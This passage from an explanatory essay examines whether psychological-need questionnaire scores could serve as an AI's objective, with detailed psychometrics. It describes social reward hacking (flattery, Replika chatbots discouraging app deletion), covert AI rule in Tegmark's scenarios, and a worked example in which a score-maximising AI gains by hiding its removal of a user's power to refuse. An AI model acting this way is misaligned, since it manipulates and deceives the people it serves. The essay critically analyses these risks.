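# Measuring psychological need satisfaction and frustration as an objective for an AI that maximises human flourishing

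## The three psychological needs and the idea of an AI that maximises them

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan founded self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation and well-being, around 1980. Its central claim is that people everywhere need autonomy (to act willingly), competence (to be effective at what they do) and relatedness (to be connected to others). Psychologists have written short questionnaires that measure how far a person's life meets or blocks these needs. The scores are numbers that a computer can maximise, so one can ask what would happen if somebody asked a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) to make humanity flourish and judged its success by these scores.

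The theory is widely studied. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) counted 33 new articles that named it in their title or abstract in 2000, 333 in 2010 and 1,795 in 2020. They also mention a 2023 review of more than 60 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones). The theory's founders and their collaborators wrote many of the overviews, so an overview that reports strong support may not be an independent assessment.

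### What the needs are

Research on the three needs began with intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, as young children do when they play. Ryan and Deci (2022) report in *Self-Determination Theory* that rewards, deadlines, evaluations and close supervision tend to weaken intrinsic motivation, while choice and positive feedback tend to strengthen it. They explain these effects by the needs for autonomy and competence, since outside pressure undermines people's sense of autonomy and positive feedback gives them a sense of competence. According to *Basic psychological need theory* (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020), researchers added relatedness later, when they studied how people come to accept dull activities as worthwhile. People do so more readily when they feel a genuine connection to whoever is encouraging them.

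"Need" has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech. Vansteenkiste and colleagues count a desire as a basic need only if satisfying it is essential to well-being and frustrating it does harm. It must also be psychological, an evolved part of human nature, distinct from the other needs, and universal. They exclude the desire for security because it typically becomes prominent when circumstances frustrate the needs they already recognise.

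Autonomy, in their definition, is the experience of volition, of acting willingly and endorsing what one does. Competence is the experience of effectiveness and mastery, which comes from using and extending one's skills. Relatedness is the experience of warmth and care, of being connected to other people and mattering to them. All three are defined as experiences, which has large consequences for any machine meant to supply them.

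Need frustration is worse than a lack of need satisfaction. In the case of relatedness at work, an employee who eats lunch with colleagues he likes, and who feels that they like him, has need satisfaction. If he feels no strong bond with anyone in the office but doesn't feel shut out, he has low satisfaction. If his colleagues go to lunch without him and he feels isolated, he has need frustration. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's page *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)* gives parallel examples for the other needs. A child may feel little interest in a school task without doing it against her will, and an athlete may struggle with a new technique without feeling like a failure.

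Need frustration implies low satisfaction, but satisfaction can be low without frustration, so the theory's proponents expect only a moderate negative correlation between the two. This matters for a maximiser because an AI that only had to remove frustration could arrange lives in which nobody attempts anything hard or depends on anyone who might let them down. Those lives might contain little satisfaction.

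### Autonomy without independence

Koestner and Holding (2021) point out that many people confuse autonomy with independence, self-reliance or individualism. In self-determination theory, autonomy means feeling volitional about one's actions, which doesn't require acting alone. Ryan and Deci write that people can be "autonomously dependent" on their partners.

By extension, people can follow advice autonomously. Suppose an AI recommends a daily walk to a man who does not much enjoy walking, and he takes it up. Ryan and Deci sort the motives for such activities by how far the person has made them his own. He may walk because his insurer pays him to (external regulation), or because he would feel guilty if he stayed at home (introjected regulation), which is still pressure even though it comes from inside him. He may be convinced that walking is worthwhile (identified regulation), and that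 conviction may also fit with his other values (integrated regulation). Autonomy increases from the first type to the last, and in the last two he is acting autonomously even though he is following an AI's advice.

A person could let an AI choose her job, her friends and her reading, endorse every choice, and report high autonomy. Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) argue that autonomy is not merely subjective but a form of functioning that shows in physiology, brain activity and behaviour as well as in experience. If they are right, a person can be mistaken about her own autonomy. A questionnaire would miss the mistake because it collects only her report, but other instruments might in principle detect it. Howard and colleagues describe a possible example for competence, an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which brain responses to feedback seemed to diverge from what people reported.

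### Why the needs look like a good target

Human wants are so numerous and varied that it is hard to give an AI a humane goal. Three needs are more manageable, although the list is still open. Howard and colleagues mention novelty and benevolence as candidates for a fourth need. So far benevolence looks more like an enhancement than a need, because doing good for others raises well-being but people who lack the opportunity may not suffer for it.

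Vansteenkiste and colleagues hold that need satisfaction and frustration should predict thriving and ill-being in everybody, whatever their culture or personality and however strongly they want a need met. If this is true, an AI could start work without first solving the hard problem of whose idea of the good life is correct. It would still have to learn how each person meets the needs, since the same job or marriage can satisfy one person's needs and frustrate another's.

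Meta-analyses broadly support a link between need satisfaction and well-being, but the evidence that the needs are essential to well-being is mixed. Howard and colleagues report on two studies that used necessary condition analysis, which tests whether a good outcome ever occurs without a given level of some factor. Across three samples of employees, Olafsen and Marescaux found that well-being generally required autonomy but did not consistently require relatedness. Ding and Kuvaas found that all three needs were necessary for thriving at work. An AI that weighted the three scores equally would be relying on a point that researchers have not settled.

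Finally, researchers already measure these needs. The BPNSFS, a 24-item questionnaire that Chen and colleagues published in 2015, is available in fifteen languages and has versions for teachers, mothers and astronauts. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's page *Richard Ryan* lists a 2023 article by Martela and Ryan on why governments should include the needs in their national accounts of well-being.

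Some designers of AI systems have also begun to work with the three needs. *Self++* (2026) is a framework, founded on support for these needs, for systems in which human and AI negotiate control. Early results in education are mixed. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites comparisons in which students taught with AI had greater satisfaction of autonomy and competence than students taught without it, and much smaller gains in relatedness. But the software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described the work they had done by relying on AI as empty and hollow. The researchers believe that both the students' autonomy and their competence had suffered, though this is an interpretation of what the students said, not a comparison of scores. It still gives reason to doubt that more help from an AI always increases need satisfaction.

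### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

An objective is whatever a system's designers have set it to increase. Designers cannot make flourishing itself the objective, so they have to choose a proxy, which is something countable that stands in for it. Need scores are more than one step removed from flourishing. A person's answer stands in for an experience, such as feeling competent, and that feeling usually goes with having some skill. Felt autonomy or competence is what a person reports, while real autonomy or competence is the control or skill she has, whatever she reports.

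Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody makes it a target. This happens because a score has several causes, and only some of them involve the thing it stands for. The score may be a fair guide while nobody is trying to raise it, but somebody who is trying will tend to use whichever causes are easiest to change. For example, people feel more competent when they acquire skills, but also when they hear that they are doing well, and Ryan and Deci write that positive feedback satisfies the need for competence. An optimiser that had only the score to go by would therefore praise a person's violin playing, which takes a few seconds, rather than teach her to play, which takes years.

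*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should make human flourishing a technical target, but warns against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise. The reason for the warning is easier to see if one imagines an AI that maximises well-being without constraints.

### Tegmark's benevolent dictator

Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, describes twelve possible futures for humanity. In the one he calls "benevolent dictator", a single superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, runs the world under strict rules "designed to maximize its model of human happiness". It works from "quite a subtle and complex definition of human flourishing", because its makers foresaw that an AI could maximise self-reported happiness by putting everybody on a morphine drip. Tegmark does not spell the definition out, but he does have the AI work out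 what utopia looks like from the preferences that evolution has left in human genes. The three needs are supposedly evolved and universal, which makes them an obvious candidate for the missing definition.

Life under the dictator is comfortable. Poverty and disease are gone. Nearly all crime is gone too, because everybody wears a device that can monitor, sedate or kill them. The AI has divided the Earth into sectors, including ones for learning, art, religion, games, wilderness and pleasure, and people may move between them.

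These people would probably score well on relatedness in a need questionnaire, since they live among others who share their tastes. Their autonomy score is harder to predict. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) sums up the scenario by saying that most people regard the AI's rule as a good thing, and a person who willingly accepts a rule is acting autonomously in the theory's sense. Yet nobody has any say in how society runs, and those who would like one keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. They would score lowest on competence. They can set themselves challenges, but everybody knows that the AI has already made the discoveries and will hand over any improvement on request. Tegmark writes at first that most people find their lives fulfilling and meaningful, and later that many end up with lives that feel pleasant but meaningless. A story cannot show which of these would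 happen, but it does show that a well-meaning AI with a subtle definition of flourishing can still leave it unclear whether people have real autonomy and competence.

In another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "protector god", an AI raises human happiness only by means that preserve people's "feeling of being in control of our own destiny", and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It secretly averts wars and plants ideas for inventions in people's sleep. Because people still feel autonomous, their honest answers to a questionnaire would reveal no problem.

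### Kirk and colleagues on social reward hacking

A version of this problem already arises with the AI assistants and companions that people talk to today. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) applies the three needs to these systems. Alignment means getting AI systems to reliably do what they ought to do. On the usual view, people specify their goals and then judge how well the AI has met them. This view assumes that the goals are stable and independent of the AI. Kirk and colleagues argue that both assumptions fail in a long relationship with a personal AI, because the relationship changes what users want and how they perceive what they get. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning an AI with human goals while allowing for the influence that the user and the AI have on each other.

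Kirk and colleagues fear a kind of reward hacking, which happens when an AI scores highly on its objective by a route its designers did not intend. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In *social* reward hacking, the AI uses social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that put short-term rewards in its objective ahead of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The rewards might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings. One example is flattery, which can be a by-product of training for user approval. Chatbots on the companion app Replika have also tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Social reward hacking can happen without anyone intending it, and Kirk and colleagues think the unintended cases may be the most worrying because they are the hardest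 to notice.

They connect each need to a dilemma. An assistant that completes a task immediately may satisfy the user's need for competence only shallowly, when some difficulty would have made the user more capable. A personalised adviser may help with difficult decisions but also shape the preferences behind them, which threatens autonomy. A companion may relieve loneliness while drawing the user away from other people.

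Kirk and colleagues have a more demanding idea of autonomy than self-determination theory does. They describe it as a capacity for choices that are "authentically our own" and not the work of some other agent. In the example of the man who walks because an AI advised it and who now believes in walking, Ryan and Deci care only that he endorses it. For Kirk and colleagues, it also matters how he came to endorse it, and he might fail their test if the AI had worked on his preferences until he agreed. He would get the same score on a questionnaire about volition whether or not the AI had done this.

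Kirk and colleagues use the needs to describe what is at stake and do not propose maximising anyone's score, but their argument applies to that proposal. A need score is surely a better objective than conversation length, because it measures something that matters to people. However, it still relies on the user's own perceptions, which social reward hacking alters. Kirk and colleagues also count it as reward hacking when an AI steers people towards preferences that are easier to fulfil. For example, the violin student may no longer feel incompetent after they stop wanting to play well.

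Psychologists developed the need scales on people whose lives nobody was arranging to raise their scores. Among such people, a high score may be good evidence that a life is going well. An AI with the scores as its objective would arrange people's lives to raise them, and it is unclear whether this would also improve what the scores are meant to measure.

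## What the questionnaires ask and how they are scored

An AI that maximised need scores would probably use the BPNSFS or something close to it, since it is the most cited questionnaire that covers both need satisfaction and need frustration. Respondents rate 24 statements, such as "I feel capable at what I do", from 1 (not true at all) to 5 (completely true) according to how well each fits their life at present. The AI's objective would not include anything these statements leave out.

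### How Chen and colleagues built the scale

In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (online 2014, print 2015), Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues wanted to replace an older set of nine statements, three for each need. When they gave the old set to nearly 700 adolescents in Belgium and China, the Chinese adolescents' answers to the three autonomy statements agreed poorly with one another. The set also had no statements about frustration.

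Seven researchers of Belgian, American or Chinese background compiled 42 statements, roughly half about satisfaction and half about frustration. They took 21 from existing questionnaires and wrote 21 more, working in English, Dutch and Chinese to find wording that suited all three. Translators then put the English version into Chinese, Dutch and Spanish, and other translators translated those versions back into English to check for changes in meaning. The researchers gave the statements to 1,051 university students: 298 in the American Midwest, 309 in Beijing, 200 in Flanders and 244 in Lima. They used a random half of the answers to choose which statements to keep and the other half to check the result.

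Their main method was factor analysis, which uses the fact that answers to some statements rise and fall together. The researcher assumes that an unobserved variable, called a factor, influences the answers in each such group, and calculates how strongly the answers to each statement are related to the factor. This figure is the statement's loading, and its square is the share of the differences between people's answers that the factor accounts for. "I feel capable at what I do" has a loading of 0.80 in the final scale, so the factor for competence satisfaction accounts for 64% of the differences in the students' answers.

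A six-factor model, with separate factors for the satisfaction and frustration of each need, fit the answers better than a three-factor model, although psychologists still dispute what the six factors represent. Chen and colleagues then removed statements in three rounds. They first removed nine, four because their loadings were below 0.50 and five because they also loaded on a factor they were not meant to measure, which left 33. They then removed four that worked differently in one of the countries. From the remaining 29, they cut the statements with the lowest loadings until each of the six subscales had four. Three per subscale would have been enough for most statistical purposes, but they wanted a spare in case a statement failed in another country.

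Three figures describe how well the final model matches the data:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than one in which the statements have nothing to do with each other. A perfect model scores 1, and Chen and colleagues accept anything above about 0.90. Theirs scored 0.97.
- The root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the mismatch that remains, with an adjustment for the model's complexity. It should be below about 0.06 and was 0.03.
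- The standardised root-mean-square residual (SRMR) is roughly the average gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts. It should be below about 0.09 and was 0.04.

The half of the sample that the researchers had set aside gave similar figures (0.95, 0.04 and 0.04). These good results mean that the answers fall into the expected groups, which could happen even if the students who reported high autonomy had little of it.

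Reliability is a separate matter. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which expresses how well the answers within a subscale agree. It depends on the number of statements, k, and on the average correlation between them, r. If the answers to each statement vary by about the same amount, then

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The 24 values of alpha, one for each of six subscales in four countries, range from 0.64 for relatedness frustration in Peru to 0.88 for competence satisfaction in the United States. With four statements per subscale, these two values correspond to average correlations between statements of about 0.31 and 0.65. Five of the 24 values are below 0.70, which *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* (2024), a systematic review of need questionnaires, gives as the usual threshold for a good alpha.

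The review also advises keeping the correlations between statements below 0.40, because statements that correlate more strongly mostly repeat one another. By the formula, an average correlation of 0.40 gives a four-statement subscale an alpha of only 0.73, so a subscale this short can hardly meet both recommendations. The competence satisfaction statements tend to repeat one another. Respondents rate how far they feel "confident", "capable" and "competent", and whether they feel they can complete difficult tasks. An AI that made people feel more capable, for example by praising them, would raise their ratings on nearly the whole subscale.

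Chen and colleagues report that university students with more need satisfaction also reported more vitality and life satisfaction, and that those with more need frustration reported more depressive symptoms. They found no sign that these links were weaker among students who had little desire for more autonomy, competence or relatedness. But all the measures were self-reports taken at a single time, so the study doesn't show what would happen to a student's life if somebody raised the scores. It therefore doesn't give an AI enough reason to supply need satisfaction to people who haven't asked for it.

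### The statements about having a say

One of several conditions for comparing countries is that each statement should be related to its factor about equally strongly in all of them. The four statements that failed this test were all about satisfaction. "I feel I can be myself in the things I do" worked badly in Peru. In Belgium, a statement about being understood and accepted by people important to the respondent was related to autonomy and competence as well as relatedness. In China, "I feel like I have a real say in the things I do" and "I feel free to do things my own way" failed.

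Chen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese wording of these two statements may bring to mind independence, which the theory distinguishes from volition. This is plausible, but it is still a guess. The statistics, from about 150 Chinese students, show that the two statements were related to the autonomy factor differently in China, but not why. The translation may be at fault, or having a say may have less to do with acting willingly for students in Beijing than for students elsewhere.

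The final scale leaves out the two statements that came closest to measuring whether people control what happens to them. Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues (2020), in *Manual of the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)*, list all 42 candidate statements, including another relevant one that was left out, about having people tell you what to do. Of the eight autonomy statements that remain, only two are about anything similar. One asks whether respondents feel "a sense of choice and freedom" in what they do, and the other whether they feel forced into many things they wouldn't choose.

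A worldwide objective needs statements that work the same way in every country, but selecting for such statements removed the ones that would have detected a loss of control. This is not a defect for the theory, since the scale is supposed to measure volition, though it is awkward for anyone who wants to give the scores to an AI.

Some adaptations in the manual happen to reintroduce items about control. The Dutch version for adults with an intellectual disability opens with a statement meaning roughly "In my life I can do as I please", and the English version for children includes "I feel free to choose which activities I do". Two versions of the same scale could therefore give an AI different incentives.

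### From 24 answers to one objective

The researcher averages the four answers in each subscale, which gives six scores between 1 and 5. An optimiser needs either a single number or a rule for trading the six scores against each other. The manual describes several ways to combine the scores but does not prescribe one. Some researchers compute overall satisfaction and overall frustration. Others compute one score per need by reversing the frustration answers (a 1 becomes a 5, a 2 becomes a 4) and averaging them with the satisfaction answers. Researchers can also combine everything into a single index.

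The choice of score would affect what an AI did. Suppose a man who has stopped attempting anything difficult scores 3 for competence satisfaction and 1 for competence frustration, while a trainee surgeon who learns fast but makes painful mistakes scores 4 and 2.5. After reversal their frustration scores are 5 and 3.5, so the man's combined competence score is 4.0 and the surgeon's is 3.75. An AI that maximised the combined score would favour the man's life, while one that maximised satisfaction alone would favour the surgeon's. With a single index for all three needs, an AI could also offset a loss of autonomy with a gain in relatedness, although the theory holds that each need is essential.

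Even the official versions differ on whether satisfaction and frustration are scored separately. The manual's scoring key for the Chinese version reverses the frustration statements and gives only three scores, one for each need. This fits the review *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment*, which says that Chen designed the 24 statements in 2013 to measure satisfaction alone and that researchers later relabelled the negatively worded half as frustration. Chen and colleagues, however, write that they meant half of their pool of statements to measure frustration from the beginning. If the review is right, some of the frustration statements may measure little more than low satisfaction.

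### A day arranged by an AI

Suppose an AI plans a translator's day. It wakes her when she likes to wake, finds her texts that she translates well, arranges lunch with a friend and chooses a film for the evening. It offers all of this as suggestions, never hurries her, and matches her tastes so well that she has never wanted to decline. At first she could decline, but then somebody changes the system to override any refusal. If she tried to skip lunch, for example, the car would take her there anyway.

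The answers below are invented, but they are what such a person might honestly give. The statements are shortened.

| Subscale | Statement | She can refuse | She cannot refuse and does not know it | She cannot refuse and knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy satisfaction | Sense of choice and freedom | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| | Decisions reflect what I want | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| | Choices express who I am | 4 | 4 | 3 |
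| | Doing what interests me | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy frustration | Most things feel like "I have to" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| | Forced to do things I wouldn't choose | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Pressured to do too much | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Days feel like a chain of obligations | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Competence satisfaction | Confident I can do things well | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Capable at what I do | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Competent to achieve my goals | 5 | 5 | 4 |
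| | Can complete difficult tasks | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Competence frustration | Serious doubts about my ability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Disappointed with my performance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Insecure about my abilities | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Feel like a failure | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Her answers don't change when she loses the power to refuse, because her day is the same as before. She scores 4.75 for autonomy satisfaction and 1 for autonomy frustration, which gives a combined autonomy score of 4.88. Chen and colleagues' students score about 3.68 on average, calculated from the averages reported for each statement.

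If she learns of the change, she rates six of the sixteen statements differently. Her sense of choice falls most, and her combined autonomy score drops to 4.0, which is still above the students' average. Her rating of the statement about feeling forced stays the same, because the statement combines being forced with doing things one wouldn't choose, and she would have chosen everything that the AI now forces on her. Her competence scores hardly change, because she still translates as well as she did.

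The scale can detect coercion. If she tried to stay at home and found herself in the car, her ratings on the items about force and pressure would rise sharply, so an AI that maximised her scores would have a reason to avoid open conflict. But it would also have a reason not to tell her about the change, since knowing about it lowers her score by 0.88 points.

Restoring the two statements that failed in China would not remove this incentive. While she doesn't know about her loss of control, she would give both a 5, because she feels that she has a say. Once she knows, she might give them a 1 and a 2, and her autonomy satisfaction would fall to 2.83 instead of 3.5. The longer scale would be more sensitive to a loss of control that people know about, so the AI would gain more by hiding it.

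### Other questionnaires for the same needs

Psychologists have many alternatives to the BPNSFS. *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* counts 31 original questionnaires and 89 further studies that adapt them. The questionnaires don't all measure the same needs. Twenty-three follow self-determination theory, but the others add more than thirty needs between them. One questionnaire for physical activity covers thirteen needs, including morality and aesthetic appreciation. The choice of needs matters more to a maximiser than to a researcher, because an AI would have no reason to preserve beauty in people's lives if its questionnaire had no statement about it, unless beauty happened to raise one of the other scores.

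The Basic Psychological Needs Scale (BPNS) is older than the BPNSFS and measures only satisfaction, with 21 statements. *Social support and psychological well-being in younger and older adults* quotes one from the autonomy subscale, which asks whether respondents feel "free to decide for myself how to live my life". This item is closer to control than anything in the BPNSFS. Researchers still use the scale, but not always in the same form. *Basic psychological need satisfaction and creativity among university students* replaced the seven-point answers with five-point ones and turned the negative statements into positive ones, to make the Chinese clearer. BPNS scores may therefore mean different things in different studies.

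The Balanced Measure of Psychological Needs (BMPN) has 18 statements, half of them negative. Many are about events. For example, respondents rate whether they "took on and mastered hard challenges", not only whether they feel able to. A person can honestly score well on such a statement only if they have attempted something, so an AI has some reason to provide challenges, although it could also provide easy tasks that seem hard. The BMPN also keeps the statements about doing things one's own way and about being told what to do.

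Psychologists tend to regard this last kind of statement as a flaw, because they distinguish the experience of need satisfaction from the conditions that support or thwart it, and being told what to do is a condition. Longo, Gunz and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring need satisfaction and frustration in educational and work contexts*, developed the Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (NSFS) in three studies with 762 participants. Its factor structure and reliability were better than those of two earlier scales, one of them an adapted BMPN. They credit the improvement to leaving out ambiguous statements and statements about the circumstances that bring about need satisfaction. Leaving these out makes sense for measuring an experience, but it means that a better scale, by the usual standards, contains less information about what other people, or an AI, are doing to the respondent.

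A few of the questionnaires in the 2024 review measure conditions rather than experiences, such as whether teachers support or thwart their pupils' needs. The review points out that the two don't always match. A person may do as he wants despite pressure from his family, or do many things against his will even though he has every freedom. If an AI had to maximise support as well as satisfaction, its objective would include its own conduct. But the score would still depend on what respondents noticed, and the translator in the example had noticed nothing.

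The numbers also mean different things on different questionnaires. On about half of those in the review, the lowest answer means that a statement is not true at all, as on the BPNSFS. On most of the rest, it means that the respondent strongly disagrees. A person who neither agrees nor disagrees with a statement about satisfaction would therefore choose the middle of one scale and perhaps the bottom of another. Some adaptations of the BPNSFS have seven answers instead of five, and the one for romantic partners runs from total disagreement to total agreement. The reviewers decline to rank the scales, but the BPNSFS is not one of the two they single out as examples of good practice.

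*Assessing Autonomy, Competence, and Relatedness Briefly* (2026) tests scales with a single statement for each need. In three studies, each with 327 to 353 people in Britain or the United States, the single statements were related to other measures almost exactly as the longer scales were. An AI could easily collect three answers a day from everybody. However, with three statements instead of 24, an optimiser has fewer answers to influence, and inconsistent answers are less likely to reveal that it has done so.

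### Questionnaires about a particular technology

All the scales so far describe a person's life, or part of it, without naming a cause. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) argue in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* that a technology's effect on people's needs depends on which part of their experience is measured. A game may satisfy the need for competence while somebody plays it and still crowd out friends and work. They therefore proposed separate questionnaires for the decision to adopt a technology, its interface, the tasks it makes possible and its effect on life as a whole. The questionnaire about life includes a statement about spending more time on the technology than one feels one should.

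These first versions did not separate satisfaction from frustration. Burnell, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction across different spheres*, revised them and added a version for the behaviour a technology supports, such as keeping up with friends. They tested the new versions on more than 1,500 users of Facebook, TikTok and online learning platforms. In their first study, every subscale had an alpha above 0.75 except two of the autonomy frustration subscales, which had alphas of 0.66 and 0.69.

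Some of the new statements are fairly directly about control, such as the statement that Facebook "does not let me use it in the ways I want to". Statements like this would suit an AI assistant better than the BPNSFS does, because they cover limits that the system imposes. But users can report only the limits they run into, and they have to know that the technology is responsible. That would be hard to judge if an AI arranged most of their lives, and impossible if it worked in secret like Tegmark's "protector god".

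Peters and colleagues call the three needs "always safe targets for design" because nobody can have too much of them. They argue that people may get too much stimulation, but nobody feels too willing to act or wishes to be less competent. This is persuasive as a claim about how people feel, but less so when people can feel that a need is met more fully than it is. If an AI made a learner driver feel more competent than he was, he would not complain, but he would be a danger on the road.

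## Statistical tests of whether satisfaction and frustration are separate

Self-determination theory treats need frustration as more than low need satisfaction, and the BPNSFS gives each its own score. Chen and colleagues' six-factor model fit their students' answers well, but this does not prove that the six factors are six different experiences. Satisfaction and frustration may be opposite ends of one scale, as hot and cold are, and may look separate only because half of the statements are positive and half negative. Anyone who set an AI to maximise the scores would have to decide between these views, because the answer affects whether to combine the two kinds of score or pursue them separately.

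### How wording can turn one need into two factors

Factor analysis uses only people's answers, not the meaning of the statements, so anything that makes answers rise and fall together can produce a factor.

A habit of agreeing can do this. Some people tick "true" more readily than others, whatever the statement. Suppose that a person's autonomy is a single quantity T, which runs from frustrated to satisfied, and that H is the strength of her habit of agreeing. Then

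satisfaction answer = aT + bH + error

frustration answer = −aT + bH + error

The need (T) moves satisfaction and frustration answers in opposite directions, while the habit (H) raises both. If T and H are uncorrelated and every quantity has a variance of 1, the correlation between two satisfaction answers is a² + b², and the correlation between a satisfaction answer and a frustration answer is b² − a².

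Suppose the need accounts for 45% of the differences between people's answers and the habit for 9%. Two satisfaction statements then correlate at 0.54, as do two frustration statements, but a satisfaction statement and a frustration statement correlate at only −0.36. If all the statements are equally good measures of the need, a one-factor model cannot reproduce this pattern, because its correlations must all be the same size apart from their sign. A two-factor model fits perfectly, with a correlation of −0.67 (−0.36/0.54) between its factors. A researcher would conclude that autonomy satisfaction and autonomy frustration are related but distinct, although in this example they are the same thing.

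The problem is hard to rule out with the BPNSFS because all twelve satisfaction statements describe good experiences and all twelve frustration statements describe bad ones, so a difference in meaning always comes with a difference in wording. A scale could separate meaning from wording by adding statements such as "I have little choice in what I do", which denies satisfaction without mentioning pressure. If answers to that statement correlated more strongly with answers about being forced and pressured than with answers about choice, wording would be the more likely explanation.

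### The case for three needs with two ends

Murphy, Watts and colleagues (2023), in *The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scales*, combined a conceptual critique of the BPNSFS with analyses of eight samples. They conclude that most of the scale's distinction between satisfaction and frustration is probably a method artifact, meaning a pattern that comes from how questions are asked rather than what they are about. They propose that the direction in which the statements are worded causes it, and they warn that studies using the scale may be reaching misleading conclusions about the theory.

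Their conclusion is limited to the scale as it "currently" stands. Being shut out by colleagues may well be a different experience from lacking close friends among them, as the theory holds, even if these 24 statements don't capture the difference.

Payne and Schimmack (2025), in *Need satisfaction and frustration are not distinct*, replicated the result of Murphy and colleagues. They think the scale measures three bipolar needs, each a single line from frustration to satisfaction, and they caution against drawing conclusions from differences between satisfaction and frustration scores. On this reading, the employee whose colleagues go to lunch without him is at the bottom of the line for relatedness, and the one who merely feels no strong bond with anybody is somewhere in the middle. By contrast, *Advancing the conceptualization and measurement of psychological need states* (2020) tests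 whether employees' needs can be in a third state, "unfulfillment". If the needs are bipolar, that state may be the middle of the line.

A study of a similar questionnaire, the NSFS, shows how hard it is to choose between these readings by comparing how well models fit. In *Dimensionality, Invariance, and Nomological Network of the Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale*, Holmquist, Stenling and colleagues (2023) tried 30 models on the answers of 2,123 recently graduated Swedish social workers and psychologists. The questionnaire has nine positive and nine negative statements. Five of the models show the difficulty. A higher CFI and a lower RMSEA mean a better fit.

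| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Three needs | 0.840 | 0.091 |
| Three needs and one factor for negative wording | 0.929 | 0.063 |
| Three needs and free links between all negative statements | 0.975 | 0.042 |
| Six factors | 0.982 | 0.046 |
| Six factors and one global factor | 0.995 | 0.027 |

A model with only the three needs fits badly. It fits much better with "free links", which let the answers to any two negative statements be related for reasons other than the needs, and then does about as well as the six-factor model. An index that heavily penalises complexity favours the three needs with free links, while a milder one favours the six factors. Holmquist and colleagues kept the six factors because the theory distinguishes satisfaction from frustration and the NSFS was built to do so. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it means the chosen model is only weak evidence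 for the theory.

The success of the free links doesn't prove that wording is responsible either. The correction adds 36 adjustable numbers, one for each pair of the nine negative statements. These could absorb a wording effect, but they could equally absorb a real experience of frustration that the statements share. The model with a single wording factor is a stricter test because it assumes one tendency runs through all the negative statements, and Holmquist and colleagues judged its fit inadequate. A simple habit of agreeing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for the NSFS.

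### One continuum behind six factors

A bifactor model is a compromise between three needs and six factors. In this model, every answer depends on a global factor, which all the statements share, and a specific factor, which only the statements in the same subscale share. Similarly, a pupil's mark in French might reflect both how good she is at school in general and how good she is at French.

Tóth-Király, Morin and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Multidimensionality of Need Fulfillment*, fitted such models to BPNSFS answers from 2,301 adults and then from a representative sample of 504 Hungarian adults. In both samples, the best model had six specific factors and one global factor, a continuum they call need fulfilment. This single global factor described the answers better than two global factors, one for satisfaction and one for frustration. The result held for both men and women.

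Satisfaction and frustration seem to be opposite ends of a global factor, but the six subscales also differ in ways that this factor does not explain. For example, *Investigating the Multidimensionality of Need Fulfillment* reports that autonomy frustration falls with age. The specific factors are not always well defined. When Holmquist and colleagues added a global factor to their six specific factors, the model fit best of those they compared, but none of the competence frustration statements still loaded significantly on the competence frustration factor. In that sample, the global factor and the other specific factors left little for that factor to explain. In a second sample, all the loadings were significant, though some were weak.

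Holmquist and colleagues rejected the global factor because, in the theory, no need can replace another, which makes an overall "need fulfilment" hard to define. An AI's designers have another reason to be wary of it. Anything that raises all the answers together contributes to the global factor, and a bifactor model cannot show how much of the factor comes from a cheerful mood, a wish to make a good impression or a life in which all three needs are met. An AI that maximised the global factor might find it easier to improve people's mood than their work, skills and friendships.

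### The reply from Marsh, Ryan and colleagues

*Basic Psychological Needs Under Constrained Autonomy* (Marsh, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent defence of six separate scores. Ryan co-founded the theory. The paper is in effect a reply to Murphy and colleagues and to Payne and Schimmack, though it doesn't cite them. It uses survey data from 1,950 Australian school leaders, about three quarters of them principals. About half completed the BPNSFS in both 2018 and 2019, and the rest in only one of those years.

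A six-factor model fit the respondents' answers far better (CFI = 0.991) than a model with three needs (0.912) or a model with one satisfaction factor and one frustration factor (0.798). But the three-need model did not account for wording. If wording affects the answers at all, that model would fit worse than the six-factor model even if there were only three needs, so the comparison doesn't test Murphy and colleagues' proposal.

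Marsh and colleagues then compared the correlations between factors within the same year with those across the two years. They report the average correlations without signs, but those between satisfaction and frustration are presumably negative.

| Scores compared | Same year | A year apart |
|---|---|---|
| The same subscale | – | 0.70 |
| Satisfaction and frustration of the same need | 0.66 | 0.51 |
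| Two needs, both satisfaction or both frustration | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Satisfaction of one need, frustration of another | 0.33 | 0.26 |

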